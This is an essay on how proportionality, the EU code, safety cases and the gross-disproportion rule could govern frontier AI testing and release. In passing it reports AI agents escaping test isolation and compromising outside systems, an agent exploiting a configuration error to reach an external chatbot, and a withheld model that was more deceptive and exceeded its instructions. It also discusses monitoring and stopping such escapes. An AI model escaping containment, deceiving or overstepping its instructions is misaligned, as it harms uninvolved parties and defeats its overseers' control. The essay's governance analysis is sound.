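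A model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit evaluator, lists getting the best out of models during testing among the things companies say they intend to do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. If poor tools or instructions made 20% of those fail the cheap first evaluation, 20 dangerous models would leave the process at that step.

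As models improve, the cheap tiers of testing also stop being informative. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find new security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing it at every stage. Running an easy screening evaluation on such a model wastes time, because everyone knows the model will pass. The regulator should go straight to the expensive tier and check whether it is still hard enough.

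### The burden on everyone else

In this version of the test, the burden being weighed is the developer's. Public safety counts as a reason to seek more information, and Mougan and colleagues give precaution considerable weight when deciding whether to continue testing. But the test does not require anyone to weigh the harm from a missed danger directly against the money saved by testing less.

To see what this can hide, suppose the cheap evaluation costs €10,000, a middle one €100,000 and a costly one €1 million. 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones succeed in the middle one, regardless of how they did in the cheap one. The costly one is always right. A model moves on to the next evaluation only if it succeeds.

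| Sequence | Average cost per model | Dangerous models cleared, per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Costly evaluation for every model | €1,000,000 | 0 |
| Cheap, then costly | €559,000 | 1 |
| Cheap, middle, then costly | €199,000 | 11 |

All three sequences are on the frontier, because none is better than another in both respects. If clearing a dangerous model does less than about €36 million of damage on average, the last sequence has the lowest total cost. Between €36 million and €441 million, the middle sequence is best, and above that, every model should take the costly evaluation. The right choice therefore depends on the average damage, which is not part of the developer's burden. A regulator that never states that figure may choose the last sequence because €199,000 looks reasonable for a test.

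An evaluation can also harm outsiders while it runs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

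Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and an account of OpenAI's costs for the evaluation would leave out Hugging Face's losses. Demanding realism makes such harm to outsiders more likely, since removing safeguards and adding tools both make an evaluation more realistic. A regulator should therefore count the risk to outsiders as part of the burden. An evaluation on isolated copies of real software might then be better than a slightly more realistic one with a route to the internet.

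Testing shortly before release may also come too late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that outside evaluators need employee-like access, because the risks also depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. Such access is far more intrusive than testing a finished model through an external interface, but it can reveal things that no milder evaluation would. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations would begin such work. A large company's consent weakens any claim that the access is excessive in principle, though it doesn't prove that a small company could bear the same burden.

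### Three other ways to justify a release

The test in this form covers only the demand for information, so a developer can evaluate a model proportionately and still release it recklessly. Other rules have to determine what happens after the evaluation. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Some developers are turning to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers in Britain have long used a rule for deciding when further precautions cost too much.

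| Approach | Question | Who has to justify the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality test | Does the benefit justify the interference? | The authority, to a court |
| EU code | Are the systemic risks acceptable? | The provider, to the AI Office |
| Safety case | Does the evidence show that the risk is low enough to proceed? | The developer, to its reviewers |
| Gross-disproportion rule | Would the next safeguard cost grossly more than it gains? | Whoever creates the risk, to a regulator or court |

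The EU code dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security refers to both proportionality and precaution, and it requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones, as Mougan and colleagues note. So proportionality affects how much work the provider must do. The release decision depends instead on which levels of risk the provider has defined in advance as acceptable. The provider releases the model only if it stays within those levels by a safety margin. It must report its reasons to the AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval before release.

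Fixing the criteria before seeing the results is good practice, as it was for the benefits office's trial. But the code also lets developers choose those criteria, as if the office could decide for itself how many wrongful flags are tolerable. One advantage of the code's approach over balancing is that it bases the decision on risk, so a developer can't justify a dangerous release by listing the model's possible benefits. The drawback is that the code allows no more risk from a model that could speed up medical research than from one that nobody needs.

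Companies' own frameworks specify the criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally that might circumvent oversight. The risks it assesses include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Like the necessity question, this standard concerns what more the company could do to reduce the harm, but "sufficiently" does not specify when it has done enough. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

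### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

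OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that during research, when nobody can yet rely on the model to behave as intended, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After release, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour, filters that block dangerous requests and investigations of misuse.

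On 20 September, during a training task, an agent exploited a configuration error to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The incident supports the claim that monitors will detect an escape, but it counted against any claim that the escape would then be stopped quickly. OpenAI has since introduced a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and an automatic pause when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

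A safety case, like the proportionality test, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. If the developer can't support a claim, the case is incomplete and the model's release should be delayed. This is stricter than the SyRI judgment, which did not require the Dutch state to prove in advance that its system worked. But a safety case covers only risk, so the developer doesn't have to show that the model does any good, or that a more limited release would not do as well.

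The decision to release a model also needs an independent judge. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review each decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not quite meet its bar for safety. The model had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaves as intended. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions.

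Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it. Companies gain financially from having the best model on the market, and a competitor with the same test results might have gone ahead. This criticism is sound. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a profitable launch, but outsiders can't tell from a single refusal what standard OpenAI applied or whether it will keep applying it. OpenAI itself wants public institutions to become better able to evaluate models before deployment.

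### Gross disproportion

The engineering rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The law required employers to prevent such accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. The judges held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If C is the cost of a safeguard and B the expected harm it prevents, the developer must adopt it unless

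C > k × B

where k is some number well above 1. The law doesn't fix k. If k is 3 and a safeguard prevents an expected €1 million of harm, the developer has to pay up to €3 million for it.

Like balancing, this rule compares two sides, but it deliberately favours the people at risk. Alexy's formula lets the authority decide either way in a stalemate, whereas the gross-disproportion rule requires the developer to add the safeguard even if its costs somewhat exceed its benefits. The word "grossly" can also favour the government, as it would have under the Canadian proposal to strike down only grossly disproportionate laws.

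One advantage of the rule for AI development is that it deals with safeguards one at a time, so nobody has to put a value on everything the model might be used for. It could determine whether a developer must spend another month testing or add a second monitoring system. But it doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A developer could adopt every reasonable safeguard and still have a model that nobody should release. British regulators therefore combine the rule with an upper limit on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally intolerable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits.

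The rule also requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is. Suppose a disaster would cost €10 billion and a safeguard would halve its likelihood. If the likelihood is 1 in 100, the safeguard is worth €50 million, and with k at 3 the developer must be willing to pay up to €150 million for it. If the likelihood is 1 in 10,000, the limit is €1.5 million. Engineers can narrow such a range for a type of valve that has failed many times before, but AI developers often can't do so for their systems.

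### When nobody knows the probability

The same gap can make it impossible to balance the benefits of a release against its risks. Suppose releasing a model now is worth €1 billion more than waiting, but might lead to a disaster costing €1 trillion. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is €9 billion, and at 1 in 100,000, the expected gain is €990 million. If informed people find both probabilities plausible, an expected-value calculation makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it.

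More testing narrows the range of plausible failure rates slowly. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. An evaluation with 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing this, yet if users give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tasks without a single failure. Even then, the result applies only to tasks like those they tried, so it doesn't cover a new kind of attack that someone invents after the release.

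Many developers respond by basing decisions on what a model can do instead of how likely a disaster is. The policies that METR compared include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are in place. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a threshold of this kind. Evaluators can check whether a model finds and exploits unknown flaws, but not the probability that someone will use it to shut down a hospital. Such thresholds make the decision more manageable but still require a judgement about risk. Astra crossed the "Critical" threshold and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, which someone had to decide were enough.

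Asking the necessity question about each way of giving people access to the model can help here. OpenAI offers advanced cyber capabilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and has a similar programme, Rosalind, for the life sciences. If the aim is to find and repair flaws in widely used software, giving access only to vetted defenders may achieve nearly as much as giving it to everyone, with much less risk. The developer would then need a good reason for the wider release. One might be that small organisations that can't pass the vetting also need to defend themselves. The developer could test this by counting how many it turns away.

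How much testing a model needs before release also depends on how it is released. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or tighten the safeguards, after an incident. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. The developer can't then switch the system off if the results are bad, as it could in the trial of a fraud detector, so it needs its strongest evidence before publishing the weights.
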